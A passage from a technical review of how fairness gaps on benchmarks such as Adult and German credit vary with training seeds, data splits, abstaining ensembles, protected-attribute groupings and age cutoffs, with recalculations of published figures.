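In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) report results for each seed of a plain model on Adult. They first removed half of the women who earn more than $50,000 to widen the difference in base rates, so the gaps between women and men are larger than on the usual data. With three seeds, the demographic parity difference was 42, 36 and 40 percentage points. A standard measure of how well the model ranks people by income was 0.89 every time, so it did not reflect the six-point range in the gap.

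Part of that range came from the decision threshold. Parikh and colleagues used validation data to choose a separate threshold for each seed, and these thresholds averaged 0.22 with a standard deviation of 0.02. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the standard deviation of the gap fell from 3 points to 1, and the average gap fell from 40 points to 24. Retuning the threshold after each training run therefore adds variation that is absent from a comparison at 0.5.

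The paper attributes its spread to training seeds but also refers to "every train/test split", so the seeds may also have changed the split and given the three models different test sets. Different test sets alone are unlikely to explain the range, because with about 3,000 women and 6,500 men in the test data, the standard error of the demographic parity difference is at most 1.1 percentage points.

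Three runs are too few to measure well how much a fairness gap varies between seeds. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 3 points estimated from three runs has a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6 to 19 points. With five runs, the interval would be 1.8 to 8.6 points, and with 50 runs, 2.5 to 3.7.

*Fairness via Representation Neutralization* (Du, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) includes a table of results from five seeds on a single split, but it is unclear which dataset was used. It is Adult in the text but MEPS in the table's heading. MEPS is a set of US medical spending records, on which they compare white and non-white people. The table's average accuracy, 81.4%, is lower than the 83.9% they report elsewhere for the same method on MEPS. This slightly favours Adult, but different settings could also explain the gap.

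The table's disparate impact ratio ranged from 0.917 to 0.931 over the five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.006. The sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates ranged from −4.1 to −5.6 percentage points. These results vary much less than the three-seed result, but the network had gone through the paper's mitigation method, which retrains only its later layers to rely less on the protected attribute. The table therefore doesn't show how much the gap varies on either dataset for a network trained without mitigation.

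### Seed results on German credit

The clearest evidence on German credit about the effect of the seed alone comes from *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021), and it concerns individuals. Black, Leino and Fredrikson trained networks that differed only in their starting weights, or in whether one particular record was in the training data, then measured which inputs most influenced each prediction. Networks with similar accuracy had, on average, fewer than two of their five most important features in common. Two borrowers with the same application could therefore get different reasons for a refusal if the bank used networks trained with different seeds.

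This is consistent with the finding that starting weights hardly affect the gap on ACSIncome, because networks can disagree about many individuals and still approve the same share of each group if the changes cancel out. German credit also has far fewer training records, so the starting weights can have a larger effect.

Black and colleagues propose training several networks and taking a majority vote of their predictions. If the majority is too small to be statistically reliable, the system gives no answer. With ten networks and a 5% error rate, at least nine have to agree, since an 8–2 vote has a p-value of 0.11. On most of their seven datasets, the system with ten networks gave no answer for 1% to 5% of people.

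If predictions for small groups vary most between training runs, as on ACSIncome, the system will probably withhold answers from those groups more often. A fairness gap calculated only from the people who got answers could then look small because the hardest cases in the smaller group had been left out. A researcher who uses such a system should report the share of withheld answers for each group.

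### Comparing the sizes

The available figures differ in what varied between runs, so they do not form a ranking of datasets:

| Data and network | Runs | What varied | Demographic parity result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult with half of high-earning women removed, tuned threshold (Parikh and colleagues) | 3 | Seed, possibly split | 36 to 42 points, standard deviation 3 |
| The same, threshold 0.5 | 3 | Seed, possibly split | Average 24 points, standard deviation 1 |
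| Adult or MEPS, after mitigation (Du and colleagues) | 5 | Seed | Ratio of 0.917 to 0.931, standard deviation 0.006 |
| German credit by recorded sex, plain network (Han and colleagues) | 10 | Seed and split | Average 7.4 points, standard deviation 4.4 |
| Celebrity photographs, after mitigation (Qian and colleagues) | 16 | Only rounding and other software effects | 27 to 40 points, standard deviation 2.9 |

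The German credit figure combines the effects of the seed and the split. The test sample alone could produce most of it, so it is weak evidence of how much retraining contributes. On Adult, which has a much larger test set, the seed can matter more than the sample of people. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) found the same in speech recognition. Across six seeds, the spread for the group with the worst results was 2.7 times as wide as the bootstrap interval from a single run.

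### What a fixed split hides

Keeping one split is the right way to isolate the effects of starting weights and data order, but it leaves out most of the error from the test sample. That error is small on ACSIncome, where the standard error of a demographic parity difference by sex is only about half a percentage point with about 39,000 test records. On German credit, test-sample error probably accounts for most of the uncertainty in a measured gap.

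A fixed split also keeps the training sample the same, so the runs do not test whether a different 700 loans would change the average gap. Black and colleagues found that changing a single training record can lead networks to disagree about individuals. On German credit, a new 70/30 split replaces about 210 of the 700 training loans.

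## Experiments that redraw the training and test data

A researcher has to resample the data to find out how much a fairness gap depends on which people are in it. A new random split changes both the training and test sets. A bootstrap keeps the test set fixed and draws new training sets, with replacement, from the original training set.

Friedler and colleagues redrew the splits and found that fairness measures varied a surprising amount between them. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, combined splits with bootstraps and concluded that variance explains most of the unfairness in standard benchmarks. Their results are good evidence that single models are unreliable, but much weaker evidence that the benchmarks are close to fair.

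### Ten splits on Adult

Friedler and colleagues ran four mitigation methods and four ordinary classifiers, none of them a neural network, on the same ten random training-test splits of Adult. They plotted each method as a rectangle centred on its mean accuracy and mean disparate impact ratio, with sides equal to the standard deviations of the two measures. A method by Zafar and colleagues, which limits the statistical link between predictions and the protected attribute during training, offered perhaps the best balance of accuracy and equality by sex, but its disparate impact ratio varied so much between splits that it might still be the wrong choice. Friedler and colleagues recommended that researchers report results and their stability over a moderate number of random splits rather than just one.

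They wanted to know whether a method still performs well when its training data change slightly. But a new split also changes the test people, and that alone moves the ratio. Their version of Adult has 30,162 complete rows, so a third of it contains about 3,300 women and 6,700 men. The sampling formulas give these standard errors for a fixed classifier:

| Share approved | Disparate impact ratio | Standard error of the ratio | Standard error of the difference |
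|---|---|---|---|
| 10.9% of women, 30.4% of men (the base rates) | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.8 points |
| 20% of each | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.9 points |
| 5% of each | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.5 points |

If a mitigation method equalises the two groups by approving very few people, the ratio of their approval rates will therefore be unstable even when the difference between the rates hardly changes. Some of the instability that Friedler and colleagues saw probably comes from their choice of measure.

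In *Through the Data Management Lens*, Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2022) evaluated 18 variants of 13 mitigation methods on three datasets, including Adult, with five fairness measures. Most methods were stable across different partitions of the training data, and they found no significant trend.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Islam and colleagues included methods that adjust a finished model's predictions, which Friedler and colleagues had left out, so the two studies covered different sets of methods. The absence of a trend also means only that no kind of method was consistently less stable than the others, and the results of each could still vary noticeably.

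The main difference is probably in what counts as stable. A standard deviation of 0.04 in the disparate impact ratio is trivial when comparing an ordinary classifier at 0.36 with a mitigated one at 0.90, but it makes a comparison between methods at 0.78 and 0.82, on either side of the four-fifths rule, nearly worthless. Friedler and colleagues had choices between such close methods in mind, and their advice holds even if most methods are stable by a looser standard.

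### From votes to self-consistency

Cooper and colleagues examined which people's predictions change, which group results from ten splits do not show. They split a dataset, drew 101 bootstrap training sets from the training part, trained one model on each, and had all 101 models classify the same test people. They repeated this for ten splits, keeping the model settings fixed and avoiding training methods that use random batches so that differences in predictions would come from the training data.

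Each test person then has 101 votes, B₀ for the unfavourable class and B₁ for the favourable one, with B = B₀ + B₁. Self-consistency is the probability that two different models, picked at random, agree about that person. There are B(B − 1) ordered pairs of models. A pair disagrees when one model comes from the B₀ group and the other from the B₁ group, which can happen in 2B₀B₁ ways. So

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / [B(B − 1)]

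For a vote of 50 to 51, the fraction is 2 × 50 × 51 / (101 × 100) = 5,100/10,100, so self-consistency is 1 − 5,100/10,100 = 0.495. For a vote of 10 to 91, self-consistency is 1 − 1,820/10,100 = 0.82.

| Votes | Self-consistency |
|---|---|
| 0 to 101 | 1.00 |
| 10 to 91 | 0.82 |
| 14 to 87 | 0.76 |
| 15 to 86 | 0.74 |
| 50 to 51 | 0.495 |

The lowest possible self-consistency score is about 0.5, which means the models split evenly on a person's result. The measure ignores the true label, so 101 models that all make the same mistake about someone are perfectly self-consistent.

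A bootstrap sample has as many records as the original training set, but some records appear several times and only about 63% of the originals appear at all. Models trained on such samples probably disagree somewhat more than models trained on new samples of the same size. This matters most on German credit because it is the smaller dataset.

Self-consistency is also related to the gap between groups. If a share p of models approve a person, the prediction for that person has variance p(1 − p), which equals (1 − self-consistency)/2. If people's predictions change independently, averaging this variance over a group and dividing by the group's size gives the variance of the group's approval rate across models.

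### Adult by sex

For Adult, Cooper and colleagues used the same 30,162 rows as Friedler's team and left sex out of the inputs. Their most detailed results come from random forests. Most people in the test set had a self-consistency above 0.9, but predictions for men were less self-consistent than those for women. The distance between the self-consistency distributions for men and women was 0.127, where 0 means the distributions are identical. The distance between racial groups in COMPAS was only 0.007.

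That is compatible with what Ganesh and colleagues found on ACSIncome, where high-earning women had the least stable predictions, although the two results seem to conflict. Nearly nine in ten women in Adult earn less than $50,000, and models' predictions match for most of them. The average for women as a whole can therefore be high even if predictions for the minority who earn more are unstable.

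The forests approved 9.8% of women and 29.8% of men on average, a demographic parity difference of 20 percentage points. This gap changed little when the data were redrawn, since each group's approval rate, averaged over the 101 forests, had a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points between splits.

Cooper and colleagues define the false positive and false negative rates in the usual way, as shares of the people with a given true label, but their published figures must be shares of the whole group. For women, the published false positive rate of 3.7% and false negative rate of 5.3% add up to the total error of 9.0%, and the same happens throughout their tables, apart from rounding. Rates defined in the usual way can't add up to the total error, because it is a weighted average of the two and has to lie between them.

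They are easy to convert. Let r be the share of a group that the model approves, a the share it approves wrongly, and m the share it misses, meaning people with the favourable label whom it does not approve. Then

base rate = r − a + m

and the ordinary false negative rate is m divided by the base rate. For women, the base rate comes to 9.8 − 3.7 + 5.3 = 11.4%, and for men to 31.7%, both close to the figures for the full Adult file. The forests therefore missed 5.3/11.4, or 46%, of high-earning women and 37% of high-earning men. In the published table, men have the higher false negative rate, 11.6% against 5.3%. The conversion reverses the direction of the gap.

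### An ensemble that can decline to answer

Bagging, which takes a majority vote of many models, usually reduces variance. Cooper and colleagues object that it only hides close votes. A person with 51 favourable votes out of 101 gets the favourable prediction, even though two more models could reverse it. Their ensemble gives an answer only if the person's self-consistency reaches a chosen minimum. They set it at 0.75, which requires at least 87 of 101 models to agree.

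This rule is stricter than the one Black and colleagues proposed for networks, which requires the majority to be statistically reliable. Even a slight majority becomes reliable with enough models, so a 52% majority among about 2,400 models would pass their test. The same majority would fail a self-consistency minimum of 0.75, however many models the researcher trained.

Cooper and colleagues tried two versions. The simple ensemble takes votes from 101 individual models. The super-ensemble takes them from 101 bagged models, each of which is already a majority vote of 51. The bagged models disagree less, so the system declines to answer less often. For random forests on Adult:

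| Women / men | Single forests | Simple ensemble | Super-ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | None | 11.2% / 28.4% | 2.0% / 5.4% |
| Error among those answered | 9.0% / 21.2% | 4.2% / 10.7% | 6.6% / 17.3% |
| Share approved | 9.8% / 29.8% | 4.8% / 21.9% | 7.7% / 26.7% |
| Missed high earners, as a share of the whole group | 5.3% / 11.6% | 3.5% / 7.6% | 4.9% / 10.7% |
| Missed high earners, as a share of high earners | 46% / 37% | 46% / 29% | 45% / 35% |

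The last row comes from the conversion above, and the others are published averages.

The simple ensemble lowers the overall error from the 17% of single forests to 8%, but mostly because it makes no prediction for the difficult cases, where it would have been wrong almost 40% of the time. The two error rates therefore cover different sets of people. The super-ensemble makes a prediction for nearly everyone and still lowers the error to 14%, which is better evidence that averaging helps.

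The simple ensemble makes predictions on Adult less fair to women by the standard definition. Among people who got an answer, the equal opportunity difference grows from about 10 to 17 points against women, because there are far fewer missed high earners among the men but not among the women. The published figures instead show the ensemble making Adult fairer too, with the gap in missed high earners falling from 6.3 to 4.1 points.

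The model gave no answer for men two and a half times as often as for women. Cooper and colleagues consider this defensible because, if the model is guessing, it is arguably better to send more men to another decision process than to guess about them. They also regard unequal rates as uncommon, which holds for most of their datasets. But on New York mortgage applications from 2017, their forests gave no answer for 36% of non-white applicants and 29% of white applicants.

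In Adult, the share of people who got no answer also varied with income, which the totals by sex don't show. Calculations from the table indicate that the simple ensemble gave no answer to about 41% of high earners of either sex, but to only 7% of low-earning women and 23% of low-earning men. High-earning women were therefore nearly six times as likely as low-earning women to get no answer. If a missing answer means no approval, the ensemble approves 32% of high-earning women and 42% of high-earning men, compared with 54% and 63% for single forests, so approval falls for both groups and the gap between them stays at about 10 points.

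Whether declining to answer is fair depends on what happens next. A careful human review could help the people affected, while a long delay or an automatic refusal would mostly harm those who qualify.

### German credit

Cooper and colleagues used the corrected German release and dropped the 310 borrowers whose code covers both men and women. That left 92 single women and 598 men who are or have been married, so their comparison by sex is also a comparison by marital status. A test set of 20% to 30% of the data contains only about 18 to 28 women.

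Models disagreed far more than on Adult. With logistic regression, the simple ensemble gave no answer to about 21% of each group, and with decision trees to 65%. Its answers look accurate and evenly spread:

| Women / men | Error of single models | Error among those answered | Share approved among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 23% / 24% | 23% / 18% | 96% / 87% |
| Decision trees | 33% / 32% | 10% / 10% | 99.6% / 97.7% |
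| Random forests | 26% / 28% | 12% / 12% | 99.9% / 98.0% |

The last column shows why the tree-based ensembles achieve near-perfect equality. They approve practically everyone for whom they give an answer, and an ensemble that never refuses anyone automatically satisfies all four fairness measures. In ordinary rates, among the people with bad loans for whom it gave an answer, the random-forest ensemble approved about 88% of the men and essentially all of the women.

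Its accuracy is no more impressive. About 10.5% of the men for whom the decision-tree ensemble gave an answer had bad loans, so approving all of them would have produced an error of about 10.5%, compared with the ensemble's 9.5%. Most of the bad risks, which are the cases that matter to a bank, were in the group that got no answer.

The error bars are also too small. For the gap in approval between the sexes under logistic regression, the paper's appendix gives 8.8 points plus or minus 1.4, but 1.4 is just the difference between the two groups' standard deviations, 4.7 and 3.3 points. For independent errors, the standard deviation of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 5.7 points here. The main text uses the correct method for a COMPAS result and gives a standard deviation of 1.8 points, while the appendix gives 0.0 for the same gap.

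### A million forests

Because the German results kept moving, Cooper and colleagues ran a much larger version with 1,000 splits and 1,001 random forests on each, just over a million in total. Cooper (2024), in *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, the doctoral thesis that grew out of this and related work, also devotes part of an appendix to how reliable the COMPAS and German results are. The averages and standard deviations over the 1,000 splits were:

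| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 28.8% ± 6.4 | 27.9% ± 2.3 |
| Wrongly approved, as a share of the group | 18.3% ± 7.2 | 17.1% ± 2.9 |
| Wrongly refused, as a share of the group | 10.5% ± 3.7 | 10.8% ± 1.8 |
| Self-consistency | 0.766 ± 0.040 | 0.769 ± 0.016 |

The paper describes this as statistical equality between the groups. The averages are close, but the million models draw on data from only 690 borrowers. The forests' overall error was 28.0%, slightly higher than the 27.7% that approving everyone would have produced.

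Training more models also cannot make up for having only 92 women. The spread between splits implies a standard error of roughly 3 to 4 points for the error gap in the wider population, even after averaging, so a real gap of 7 points in either direction would be compatible with these results. The evidence on false positives is weaker, because only 25 of the women had bad loans. Cooper and colleagues say the dataset is too small to generalise from reliably. It is safer to conclude only that the rerun did not find a difference, since it could not have ruled one out.

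The self-consistency figure is more useful. An average of 0.77 means that two forests disagree about nearly one borrower in four. The variance of a typical person's vote is then (1 − 0.77)/2, or about 0.115. Suppose younger and older borrowers are equally affected and their predictions change independently. In a test set with 57 younger and 243 older people, the age gap would vary between forests with a standard deviation of

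√(0.115/57 + 0.115/243) = 0.05

or 5 points, from the training sample alone. Similar borrowers' predictions probably change together, which could make the real figure larger.

### Does variance explain most measured unfairness?

Cooper and colleagues argue that models trained on the same benchmark have very different error gaps, some against one group and some against the other, but that the groups' error rates are nearly equal when averaged over many models. They therefore argue that a large gap reported from a handful of models may be due to chance, and that a mitigation method that removes the gap may have fixed a problem that would have disappeared with averaging over more training runs.

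The same procedure can produce models with higher error for either group. Among 1,010 random forests on COMPAS, one had an error 9 points higher for non-white defendants and another had an error 7 points higher for white defendants. But some of this variation comes from the test sample. The three forests with the largest excess error for white defendants all came from the same one of ten splits, which would be very unlikely if only the training sample mattered.

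The claim that the average is fair runs into the definition of the error rates again. For logistic regression on COMPAS, the published gaps are 2.1 points for false positives and 2.4 for false negatives. Converted to ordinary rates:

| COMPAS, logistic regression | Non-white | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 29% | 21% | 8 points |
| False negative rate | 37% | 53% | 16 points |

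These are averages over 101 models and ten splits, so variance cannot explain them. Dividing by the size of the whole group made them look small because it mixes the error rates with the groups' different base rates. COMPAS is one of the paper's main examples of a benchmark that is close to fair, but it is not close to fair by the standard definition.

Even by the published figures, the claim applies less widely than it seems to. The paper names Adult as one of two exceptions, but logistic regression also has a false negative gap of 4.9 points by sex on the California part of ACSIncome and 4.0 points by ethnicity on Texas mortgage applications. Neither gap shrinks much in the ensembles.

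The claim also concerns only error rates. On Adult, the demographic parity difference stays between 17 and 20 points for every model and ensemble in the tables. On COMPAS, the simple ensemble of random forests nearly doubles the difference, from 13 to 24 points. Someone who cares about equal approval rates has no reason to think variance is the main problem.

On small datasets, a gap measured in a single model is poor evidence of what the training method tends to produce, and a method that appears to close such a gap may have had no effect. On Adult, however, the gap in approvals between men and women appears in every redraw of the training and test data.

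### The model that makes the decision

A fairness gap averaged over many models describes the training method and can hide unfairness in the single model a borrower faces. If half of a bank's possible models favour women and half favour men by the same amount, the average gap is zero even though every model is unfair to somebody. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the average they report as their baseline may not match the result of any individual model.

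Deploying the ensemble is a partial solution, because it is a specific system that a bank could use. When Cooper and colleagues bootstrapped the whole procedure again, nearly all of the ensemble's predictions stayed the same, so the predictions it makes no longer depend much on which training sample was drawn. But it makes no prediction for some people, including two-thirds of the applicants in German credit when it uses decision trees, and their cases have to be decided another way.

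### What carries over to neural networks

None of the detailed results above come from neural networks. Cooper and colleagues trained some, but their published tables cover only logistic regression, decision trees and random forests. They avoided random batches in training, so their networks would not have shown the effects of data order, which are the main source of variation when researchers retrain with new seeds.

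Results vary too much by model type to guess the missing figures. On Adult, the simple ensemble gave no answer for 2% of women and 4% of men with logistic regression, but for 18% and 38% with decision trees. A small, well-regularised network might behave like logistic regression, while one with 81,000 parameters trained on a few hundred loans could easily be closer to decision trees. Cooper and colleagues mention later work by Ko and colleagues in which fairness improved in ensembles of deep networks, though on different tasks.

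The experiment would take little compute on German credit. A researcher could train 101 networks on bootstrap samples with one fixed seed, then 101 on the full training set with different seeds, and compare each borrower's self-consistency between the two groups of networks. Repeating this over many train/test splits would show how much of the variation in the age gap comes from the training loans, the seed, and the few dozen younger borrowers in each test set.

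## How results change with the choice of protected attribute

For the same trained classifier and test set, the demographic parity gap on Adult is roughly half as large between races as between sexes. On German credit, the gap is roughly twice as large between age groups as between the recorded sexes. Averaging over seeds and splits doesn't remove this difference, because most of it is already in the labels.

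### The gap before any training

The table gives group sizes, base rates and the resulting gaps in the labels, counted over each complete file:

| Comparison | Unprivileged group | Privileged group | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 16,192 women, 10.9% | 32,650 men, 30.4% | −19.5 points | 0.36 |
| Adult, race | 7,080 non-white people, 15.3% | 41,762 white people, 25.4% | −10.1 points | 0.60 |
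| German credit, age | 190 aged 25 or under, 57.9% | 810 older, 72.8% | −14.9 points | 0.795 |
| German credit, recorded sex | 310 "women", 64.8% | 690 "men", 72.3% | −7.5 points | 0.90 |

A network that predicted every label correctly would have exactly these demographic parity differences and disparate impact ratios. It would pass the four-fifths rule only on the German comparison by sex, where the code doesn't separate women from men.

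The race figures depend slightly on data cleaning. Le Quy and colleagues count 38,903 white and 6,319 non-white people after dropping rows with unknown values. Dropping these rows removes 10.7% of the non-white people in Adult but only 6.8% of the white people.

Some researchers also test age on Adult. Le Quy and colleagues' usual grouping has 35,066 people aged 25 to 60 and 10,156 who are younger or older, most of whom earn less than $50,000. Since 24.8% of the cleaned rows have the favourable label, the base rate for the 25-to-60 group is at most 32%, which it would reach only if nobody outside that range earned more than $50,000. Both groups are large enough that chance has little effect on the results.

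### From labels to predictions

d'Alosio, Hort and colleagues (2026), in *FairRF*, a paper on a mitigation method, report a useful comparison among their baselines. They trained ordinary classifiers on 20 splits of each dataset and calculated the fairness measures for two protected attributes. The accuracies are the same for both attributes, so the models almost certainly are too, and only the groups being compared differ. None of these baselines is a neural network. The figures are absolute demographic parity gaps in percentage points, with the standard deviation over splits:

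| | Adult, race | Adult, sex | German credit, age | German credit, recorded sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in the labels | 10.1 | 19.5 | 14.9 | 7.5 |
| Random forest | 10.2 ± 0.6 | 19.1 ± 0.6 | 12.8 ± 4.0 | 6.1 ± 4.5 |
| Logistic regression | 9.9 ± 0.7 | 18.8 ± 0.6 | 20.2 ± 7.3 | 10.2 ± 5.9 |
| Support vector machine | 8.7 ± 0.7 | 18.5 ± 0.7 | 15.4 ± 6.0 | 10.5 ± 4.0 |

On Adult, the gaps in the predictions are close to those in the labels. Hirzel and Feffer (2023), in *A Suite of Fairness Datasets for Tabular Classification*, found the same tendency with boosted trees on 20 datasets, although the two gaps were not always equal.

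On Adult, the gap differs between attributes by about nine points, many times the variation between splits. The German figures are much less reliable. If the age and sex gaps varied independently, the random forest's age gap would be smaller than its sex gap on roughly one split in eight. Taking absolute values also biases the gaps upwards. With 300 test loans and 70% of borrowers approved, a model with no true gap between the recorded sexes would have a measured gap of 4.6 points on average, not far below the random forest's 6.1.

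The choice of attribute matters less for equal opportunity, at least on Adult. The random forest's absolute equal opportunity difference is 4.9 points by race and 8.0 by sex, each with a standard deviation of more than 2 points. Equal opportunity compares only people who earn more than $50,000, so the difference in base rates doesn't affect it directly. Whether a model is more unfair by sex than by race can be clear under demographic parity but doubtful under equal opportunity.

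### White against non-white, and five separate groups

The label gap for white and non-white people in Adult is an average over groups with very different base rates:

| Race in Adult | People | Base rate | Difference from white people | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 41,762 | 25.4% | | |
| Black | 4,685 | 12.1% | −13.3 points | 0.48 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1,519 | 26.9% | +1.5 points | 1.06 |
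| American Indian or Eskimo | 470 | 11.7% | −13.7 points | 0.46 |
| Other | 406 | 12.3% | −13.1 points | 0.48 |

Asian people and Pacific Islanders are about a fifth of the non-white group but 38% of its high earners. Without them, the non-white base rate would be 12.1%, and the gap between it and the white base rate would be 13.3 points instead of 10.1. A network could therefore reduce the white/non-white gap by predicting high income for more Asian people and Pacific Islanders, whose base rate is already above the white one, without helping anyone else in the non-white group.

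Friedler and colleagues offer two versions of the disparate impact ratio for attributes with several groups. The binary version merges all the unprivileged groups into one, while the average version takes the mean of their separate ratios. On Adult's labels, the binary version gives 0.60 and the average version gives 0.62. The average version weights each group equally whatever its size, so the 406 people in "Other" count as much as the 4,685 Black people. The high Asian ratio still pulls the average up, and neither result shows that three of the four groups have ratios below 0.5.

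Reporting each group separately solves that problem but makes some estimates very uncertain. A test set of a third of Adult contains about 18 American Indian or Eskimo high earners. If a network correctly identifies 60% of them, the standard error of the group's true positive rate is about 12 percentage points. At the same rate, the standard error for Black people, with about 190 high earners, is 3.6 points. A sensible compromise would be to report the Black/white comparison by itself and include results for the smaller groups with their wide confidence intervals.

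### Race and sex combined

Friedler and colleagues also ran four mitigation methods on ten splits of Adult, using race, then sex, then a combination of the two (with values such as "White-Woman") as the protected attribute. The disparate impact ratio was generally higher for race than for sex, where it stayed low even after mitigation. Every method's ratio for the combined attribute fell between its ratios for race and sex. The results of Zafar and colleagues' method already varied considerably between splits for sex, but they varied much more for the combined attribute than for either race or sex alone.

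It may seem odd that the combined ratio is not the worst of the three, since non-white women should face both disadvantages. The grouping explains it. Methods that accept only two groups need one privileged combination, presumably white men, and put everyone else in the other group. Base rates in Adult's 32,561 training rows show the effect:

| Comparison in the training rows | Base rates | Ratio |
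|---|---|---|
| Non-white and white people | 15.3% and 25.6% | 0.60 |
| Women and men | 10.9% and 30.6% | 0.36 |
| Everyone else and white men | 13.1% and 31.8% | 0.41 |
| Non-white women and white men | 7.1% and 31.8% | 0.22 |

Nearly two-thirds of "everyone else" are white women, and only 16% are non-white women. The combined comparison therefore mostly repeats the comparison by sex, slightly diluted by non-white men, whose base rate is 21.9%.

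Software can define the combination of race and sex differently. IBM's *Source code for lale.lib.aif360.datasets*, part of the machine-learning library Lale, gives Adult's disparate impact as 0.23 with race and sex as the protected attributes. That is close to the ratio between non-white women and white men, so the calculation probably leaves out white women and non-white men. A reader comparing this 0.23 with another program's combined ratio of 0.41 might think one dataset was much less fair than the other, although both figures describe the same labels.

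A third definition is the difference between the highest and lowest approval rates among all the combinations. d'Alosio and colleagues call this the worst-case scenario, and it would be 24.7 points on the labels above. They also use an average over the combinations. As printed, their formula for demographic parity averages the approval rates rather than the gaps between them, so a model could improve its score by approving fewer people from every group.

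Closing the gap between women and men in Adult would leave most of the gap between races in place. Le Quy and colleagues suggest that a classifier made fair by sex might become fair by race too, because their analysis found a direct link between the two columns. The link does exist in Adult, where half of the Black people in the training rows are women, compared with 31% of the white people. But if non-white people had the same proportion of women as white people, their base rate would rise only from 15.3% to 17.3%, leaving about 8 of the original 10 points of the race gap.

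### Which side of 25

Kamiran and Calders chose the usual age cut on German credit, at 25, because it offered the most potential for discrimination.

Choosing the age cutoff with the largest gap exaggerates the gap, for the same reason that choosing the best seed makes a network look fairer than it is. Ages in the file run from 19 to 75, which allows up to 56 cutoffs. At 25, the label gap is about four standard errors from zero, and a gap that large would occur by chance about once in 19,000 tries. Multiplying that probability by 56 to allow for the search gives only 0.3%. The difference in repayment between younger and older borrowers is therefore probably real, but it would probably be smaller at the same cutoff in a new sample of loans.

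The rule also leaves unclear whether 25-year-olds count as young, and the file has 41 of them. AIF360, IBM's fairness toolkit, put them in the older, privileged group in version 0.2.3 but moved them to the young group in version 0.3.0. The documentation of both versions credits Kamiran and Calders with the rule. AIF360's second German credit loader, written to work with scikit-learn, still puts 25-year-olds in the privileged group. IBM's Lale library counts them as young on German credit but as privileged on the Bank Marketing data.

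| | 25-year-olds counted as young | 25-year-olds counted as older |
|---|---|---|
| Younger borrowers | 190, 57.9% good | 149, 59.1% good |
| Older borrowers | 810, 72.8% good | 851, 71.9% good |
| Difference in base rates | −14.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.795 | 0.82 |
| Standard error of a network's gap, 300 test loans | 6.7 points | 7.4 points |

Of the 41 borrowers aged exactly 25, 19 had bad loans, a higher rate than among borrowers under 25. Counting them as young therefore widens the gap between the young and older groups, which fits the original aim of finding the largest gap. A perfectly accurate network would fail the four-fifths test if 25-year-olds were counted as young and pass it if they were counted as older.

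A two-point difference is small compared with the standard error on a single test set, but averaging over splits doesn't remove it. Someone who upgraded AIF360 halfway through a project could see the average gap change even though the model hadn't.

### Leaving the attribute out of the inputs

Researchers need the protected attribute to measure a gap, but they don't have to give it to the network. In some applications the law requires its removal.

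What removal does depends on how well the other columns predict the attribute. Let x be a person's remaining features and A the protected attribute. A network that has learned the probabilities perfectly without A will output

P(Y = 1 | x) = Σₐ P(A = a | x) · P(Y = 1 | x, A = a)

If x determines A exactly, one of the weights P(A = a | x) is 1 and the rest are 0, so the prediction is the same as if the network had received A. If x contains no information about A, two people with the same x but different A get the same blended prediction, and the groups have the same average prediction. When A is sex, Adult is much closer to the first case for married people, because the relationship column records them as "Husband" or "Wife".

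Little and colleagues measured how much each column contributes to the gap between the sexes. They trained 2,000 random forests on Adult, each on a random fifth of the rows and a random fifth of the columns. A column's score is the average unfairness of the forests that lacked it minus the average unfairness of all the forests, so a negative score means the forests without that column were fairer than average. "Relationship: Husband" had the most negative score of the 96 one-hot columns. Weekly hours also increased the gap but were important for accuracy.

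Little and colleagues explain the result for "Husband" by its direct connection to gender. The labels point to a second reason, which is that the column also identifies married people:

| Adult's training rows | Share of men | Share of women | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husbands and wives | 61% | 15% | 45% |
| Everyone else | 39% | 85% | 7% |

Wives earn more than $50,000 slightly more often than husbands do, 47.5% against 44.9%. Married people earn that much far more often than everyone else, and a far larger share of men than women in Adult are married. Becker's filter on adjusted gross income may have caused some of the difference by marital status, since a couple can file one joint tax return. Suppose a network was given only whether each person was a spouse, not their sex, and predicted the base rate of that person's row in the table. Its average predicted probability would be about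 30% for men and 12% for women, a gap of nearly 18 points, which is nine-tenths of the gap in the labels.

Deleting the sex column or merging "Husband" and "Wife" into one category therefore can't do much on Adult. Cooper and colleagues' random forests had no sex column and still approved women 20 percentage points less often than men. Deleting the relationship column would probably achieve less than the column's score suggests, because the marital-status column carries most of the same information. In Little and colleagues' experiment, a forest that lacked "Husband" had only about a one-in-five chance of including any particular substitute column, but a network trained on the full file would have all of them.

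People can disagree about whether a gap that comes from marital status is unfair to women. Someone who thinks marriage is a legitimate predictor of income will see most of the sex gap as explained. US fair lending law protects marital status itself, so someone applying it would have reason to object to using marital status as a predictor as well as to the gap.

### Running many defensible combinations

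The three attributes, several groupings and two ways of handling the inputs discussed so far give a dozen or more versions of the same test. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) adapted multiverse analysis, a technique from psychology that runs every combination of reasonable choices and reports the full range of results. They rejected Adult because of its arbitrary income threshold and used ACSPublicCoverage, a newer census dataset for predicting who has public health insurance. They used race, in nine categories, as the protected attribute, and their models were logistic regression, elastic net, random forests and boosted trees.

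Their first experiment varied nine design decisions:

- which protected attributes to leave out of the inputs (none, race, sex or both)
- which racial groups to drop from the training data
- how to scale the numbers, group ages, group incomes and encode categories (four separate decisions)
- the type of model
- whether the split kept the proportions of labels, races or both equal in the training and test data
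- the decision threshold

These give 61,440 combinations. The fairness measure was the largest gap between any two racial groups in either true positive rate or false positive rate. It ranged from 0 to 1, the full possible range, and correlated only weakly with accuracy.

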